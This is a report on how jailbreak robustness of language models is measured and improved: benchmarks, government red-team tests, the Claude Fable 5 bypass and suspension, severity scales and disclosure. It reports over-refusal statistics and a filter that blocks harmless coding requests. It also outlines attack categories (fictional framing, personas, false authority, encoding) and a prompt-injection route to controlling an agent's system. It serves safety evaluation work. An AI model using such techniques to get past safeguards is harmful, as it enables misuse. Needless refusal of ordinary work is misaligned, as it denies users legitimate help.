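The Space Lab also describes a test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 5 controlled a web browser. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic added probes that look for injections and a classifier that checks risky actions. Because only the safeguards changed, this comparison is better evidence of their effect than any ranking of different models. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios,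 the true rate could still be about 2%.

### How fixed rankings age

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran an early public ranking called *Adversarial Robustness* that used 1,000 fixed prompts. Ten full-time testers wrote the prompts, mostly without targeting any particular model, and a colleague who had not seen the models' responses chose which to include. Each prompt was a single message, for simplicity. Scale ranked models by the number of seriously harmful responses they gave. It marked the ranking as deprecated in January 2025.

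Scale AI's later benchmark, *Fortress*, corrects several weaknesses of fixed tests. For each prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions to assess how much dangerous information a response contains. Three judge models answer the questions, and the score is the average share of "yes" answers. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, so the benchmark also measures over-refusal. Scale published 500 of the harmful prompts and kept the others private to reduce the risk that developers train on them.

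Some of the results are hard to interpret as changes in robustness over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a risk score of 12.96, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scores 20.52 with reasoning off. The difference is larger than the margins of error. However, the older model also refused 21% of the harmless prompts, which probably lowered its risk score. DeepSeek R1 had the opposite pattern, with a risk score of 74.39 and only 0.5% of harmless prompts refused.

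Keeping prompts private prevents their exact wording from entering training data, but a fixed set still misses newer techniques. Scale's experts developed the Fortress prompts against leading models of the time, and prompts that fooled those models may reveal little about weaknesses in later ones. Regular new contests, such as Gray Swan's, avoid this problem, but scores from different months are harder to compare, so trends are harder to measure.

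### The UK institute's repeated tests

One way around this is to let expert attackers use whatever works and measure how long they need. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Its experts look for universal jailbreaks in each system and record how long it takes to find one. By then, they had found at least one in every system they tested.

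The time testers needed to jailbreak models rose steeply in some cases. UK AISI reports a 40-fold increase for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same result as a roughly 40-fold improvement. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

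This is the clearest evidence that the safeguards of deployed models have become harder to defeat. But the experts could still break every system tested, so whether vulnerability fell depends on the threat model. Seven hours of expert work would deter many casual attackers, but a determined group with the right skills could put in that time.

The 40-fold figure compares two selected models and is not an industry average. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that progress was greatest in biological misuse and uneven elsewhere. Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and says that models with public parameters were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

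The testers also change. If they became more skilled between the two tests, the real improvement was larger than 40-fold. But the institute tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, so a company may have blocked the techniques the institute's testers knew best. The next search would then take longer even if the system remained equally vulnerable to other techniques. The time needed to find a single jailbreak also depends partly on luck.

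### Testing, safeguards and the credit for progress

Greater ability does not seem to explain why some models resist attacks better than others. Davies compared models' scores on ability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks and found that ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. He credits engineering investment instead. His explanation is supported by the fact that progress has been concentrated in biology, where developers have put special effort into safeguards. A general improvement in models would probably have helped in other areas too.

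FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best systems to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards. It notes that Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI added layered defences to ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies' models passed its test in 2026. But FAR.AI did not remove individual safeguards to measure their effects, and Anthropic and OpenAI may differ from xAI and Google in many other ways, such as how often they test their systems and how quickly they respond.

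Testing probably deserves some of the credit. UK AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses, and FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* argues that disclosure and repeated improvement make each generation of models more robust. Both organisations test models for a living, so they have reason to favour testing. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* argues more generally that clear problems and evaluations have sped up progress in many parts of machine learning and should do the same for safeguards. This is a version of the middle claim, but the institute's data can't confirm it because the companies were testing their systems and adding safeguards at the same time.

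FAR.AI's ranking provides some evidence that having tests available is not enough. Most of its techniques came from public sources, so all four companies could have tried them before release. FAR.AI also says that defences against these techniques were publicly known and already in use at other companies, which is the basis for its proposed minimum standard. Yet two of the four models failed hundreds of times. Their developers may have skipped such tests, or run them and released the models anyway. Either way, they had the means to find the weaknesses and a known way to reduce them.

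## Cases in which a test changed a safeguard, a release or a rule

The makers of Grok and Gemini sold models that widely known attacks could break. Other developers have repaired their safeguards because outsiders broke them. In June 2026, a single bypass led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's newest public model for more than two weeks. Whether these responses made people safer depends on what the developer changed and whether anyone attacked the system again.

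### Repairs after government tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described repairs they had made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could have controlled the computer system the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

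Anthropic let both institutes attack versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The testers found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system to remove the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that attack.

In both cases a finding clearly led to a repair, but the evidence that vulnerability fell is mostly the companies' statements that they had fixed the problem. Such a statement is more convincing for ChatGPT Agent, because correcting an error in ordinary software stops every attack that depends on it. A jailbreak can usually be reworded, so blocking one version is weak evidence that the others will fail. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a jailbreak rose 40-fold, which is closer to a direct measurement of reduced vulnerability, but nobody knows how much of that rise resulted from the institute's reports to the companies.

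### The bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. According to the Miami Herald (2026), they reported this to the US Commerce Department and not directly to Anthropic, although Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable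 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic officials told the government that the technique was fairly simple, worked on other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

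Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It says that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it was right to make the comparison, because a bypass is much less dangerous if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

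A successful bypass of Fable 5's classifiers can be almost harmless, because they block many requests that are probably innocent. They also block clearly harmful requests, such as a request to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could help attackers or defenders. Anthropic calls the probably innocent requests it blocks a safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin but not to the more dangerous ones. Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, in or near this minor category.

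When a developer widens its safety margin, the system blocks more requests, so testers have more blocks to bypass and may find more jailbreaks even though it has become safer. The usual measure of robustness, attack success rate, would not distinguish help with routine debugging from help with ransomware if it counted every bypass equally.

### What the new filter achieved

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's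 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the fix was a single filter tuned to block one technique. The 99% therefore measures resistance to an attack the developer already knew about. Anthropic did not report how often the filter stopped reworded versions of the attack, or what share of attempts the old safeguards had blocked, so the result could reflect a large improvement in cyber safeguards or almost none beyond this technique.

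The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The repair sharply reduced the measured success rate of one attack, but if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same things, it inconvenienced programmers and hardly reduced the danger. If the government was right to be alarmed, the repair mattered more, though it still covered only one technique.

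The suspension itself protected the public more crudely. For about 18 days, nobody could misuse Fable 5 through Anthropic's services, whatever jailbreak they had, but security staff could not use it to find and fix vulnerabilities either. The test result changed who had access to the model faster than any retraining could have. This case does not show that restricting access was a proportionate response.

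Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently, and monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. These procedural changes may lead to quicker repairs, but Anthropic has not reported any measurement of their effect on vulnerability.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

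Part of the dispute over Fable 5 arose because developers and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Four scores determine the level: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it.

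If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it is rated level 0. Otherwise the scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, for example.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that does so today rates zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

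Amazon's technique would also seem to score zero for capability gain, based on Anthropic's own comparison with other models. Anthropic proposed a scale on which the finding that led to its product being shut down would probably get the lowest possible rating. That is a reason to let outsiders do the scoring, though comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later released a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. According to Kumari's *Explained*, it also covers only cyber jailbreaks and aims to help companies decide which weaknesses to fix first. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware notes that the framework strongly resembles Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The framework has four scores,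 each from 0 to 3. The table shows the lowest and highest levels of each.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
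| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The gain and scope scores measure severity, the deployment and discovery scores measure likelihood, and together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can move the result in either direction. For instance, a jailbreak that makes a model help overload a website would gain an attacker little, since criminals already sell that service. The Forum adds that developers should still deal with a problem that scores zero, through ordinary security practices and usage policies.

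Both schemes compare a jailbreak with whatever else is available at the time, so a rating can fall while the model stays just as vulnerable. For example, a rival could release a capable model with weak safeguards. Once attackers can get the same help from that model, they gain nothing by jailbreaking a better-protected one. This comparison is reasonable for deciding which repair is most urgent today, but it would make the ratings a poor record of whether safeguards are improving. It could also give every developer an excuse to wait for the others.

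The Forum's framework is a non-binding draft, open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. The closest thing to an obligation is Anthropic's promise to start deploying preliminary protections immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. A shared scale may still be useful to companies that already exchange information under the agreement the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. But the scale only rates known jailbreaks, and it doesn't test whether the repair works.

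### A minimum standard for known attacks

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards 1.0, published with its ranking in July 2026, specifies attacks that a model should withstand before anyone needs to rate them. Developers should have "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily found version of these attacks can reliably get usable help with cyber attacks or mass-casualty weapons.

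The *AI Security Leaderboard* report sorts the 67 techniques by their role in an attack:

- 23 carry the harmful request, for example by placing it inside a fictional document.
- 21 support the request, for example by giving the model a persona or appealing to a false authority.
- 17 change its form, by encoding the text or turning it into an image, for example.
- 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

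FAR.AI expects companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, so it mostly wrote its own versions of published techniques. A model that has only learned to recognise the well-known prompts should do badly on these. Like the ranking, the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI intends to include in later versions.

The ranking's threshold for an attack that works "reliably" is success on three quarters of a domain's requests, so an attack that worked on 53 of 72 would not count. A model could therefore pass and still answer many harmful requests, so buyers should not take a pass to mean that the attacks failed.

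The report also recommends defences that developers already use: monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, putting separate filters on inputs and outputs, and training the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. It advises developers to turn newly discovered jailbreaks into templates for future tests. This is an example of the middle claim, because FAR.AI pairs a test with existing defences that it says are good enough to pass. FAR.AI did not test the defences one by one, so the report does not show developers which to adopt first.

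Developers don't have to meet the standard, so FAR.AI relies on publicity and hopes that its results will encourage them to compete. So far, it has not published tests of a system from before and after its developer saw the results. Grok 4.5 did better in biology than Grok 4.3, but the tests were only about two weeks apart, and FAR.AI does not report that xAI had received the first results by the time of the second test.

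A developer can ignore a poor rank with little consequence if customers care more about price or ability. Other developers can then make their own models harder to misuse, but this may only move the misuse elsewhere, because an attacker who fails with Claude can try Grok instead.

FAR.AI warns that passing a test has limits. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article that FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks. That was one of the two models on which FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks had found no universal jailbreak.

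### Testing duties in law

Some laws require developers to test their models. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

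The duty to mitigate risks means that a developer can't simply ignore a bad result. But Article 55 does not set an attack success rate above which the developer must withhold a model, or specify which attacks to use. A lenient regulator might accept a reassuring result from a weak test, although a strict one could object under the requirement to use state-of-the-art methods. The retests of published defences show how much a stronger test could change the result.

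In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028, so it has no results yet. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but this would reveal little about security unless the auditor also checks how hard the testers tried. Neither law has yet led to a measured fall in vulnerability, so for now they are evidence only of procedure.

The US government's order on Fable 5 had a much more immediate effect than either law, but it was not based on an agreed threshold. Anthropic argues that strong regulation should apply the same rules to all developers of leading models, through a durable and transparent process. A threshold fixed in advance would make decisions more predictable, but it would be hard to set because attack success rates vary so much with the attacker, the judge and the number of attempts.

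### What conferences could enforce

Conferences can change which defences researchers publish, and therefore which ones developers hear about. Beyer and colleagues want authors to follow best practices, reviewers to consistently reject papers that don't, and organisers to make those practices mandatory. They say some leading conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, have begun to include such guidelines but should make them more prominent. They also want the guidelines adapted to each subfield, because researchers won't take unrealistic or irrelevant rules seriously.

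Beyer and colleagues also propose that every new dataset come with a small fixed set of prompts, so that researchers who can't afford full tests can try out ideas. Reviewers would still expect results on the full set for a paper's main claims. Beyer and colleagues see a risk that reviewers would start to accept results on the small set as sufficient, which would give researchers even less reason to run the full test.

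Reviewers could enforce some of these rules fairly easily, because they can see whether a paper reports uncertainty, tests for over-refusal, describes its settings and includes a manual check of the judge. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses, which is little work compared with developing a defence.

A reviewer will find it much harder to tell whether the attacks were strong, because an inventor can describe a test as adaptive after only a half-hearted attempt to break the defence. Leading machine-learning conferences had accepted all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Mandatory rules would probably make papers easier to compare and retest, but they might not keep out defences that fail unless conferences also had someone other than the inventor attack each defence before publication.

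### Publishing failures

Public results can put pressure on a developer only if they include the bad ones. Gray Swan argues that the leading laboratories keep much of their safety data private, which lets them choose what to reveal. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 repair has this limitation, since it gives one favourable figure and summarises CAISI's opinion without CAISI's numbers. Gray Swan promises to publish every result on its own tracker, which prevents a company from hiding a poor score there. But the laboratories are also Gray Swan's customers, so this depends on Gray Swan following its conflict-of-interest policy.

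FAR.AI publishes the kinds of technique its test uses and suggests that developers could generate millions of combinations of them to collect data for improving safeguards. A company that did so would probably score better in the next round and might become safer against common attacks. But the experiments with R2D2 and Gemini 2.5 suggest that it could improve little against other kinds of attack. FAR.AI can draw new combinations each time, so developers cannot memorise the answers, but the techniques will stay the same until it revises the standard.

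Publishing failures can also help attackers. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers who request it. The two rating schemes explicitly account for this risk. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets the maximum score for discoverability if it is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its rating even if the model hasn't changed.

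Anthropic defends disclosing ordinary software vulnerabilities, citing the US government's view that responsible disclosure is nearly always in the national interest. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks. A software company can usually fix the faulty code and send customers the update, but some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model and may take a long time to block. In those cases, it makes more sense to report the jailbreak privately and allow time for a fix. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need effective channels for such reports. Anthropic has opened one through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

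The Fable 5 case may discourage people from using such channels. Researchers now know that reporting a fairly minor bypass can lead to a worldwide shutdown, and developers know that inviting outsiders to test a model can lose them weeks of sales. If companies respond by giving fewer outsiders access, governments will have fewer test results to act on, although they will act on them more forcefully.
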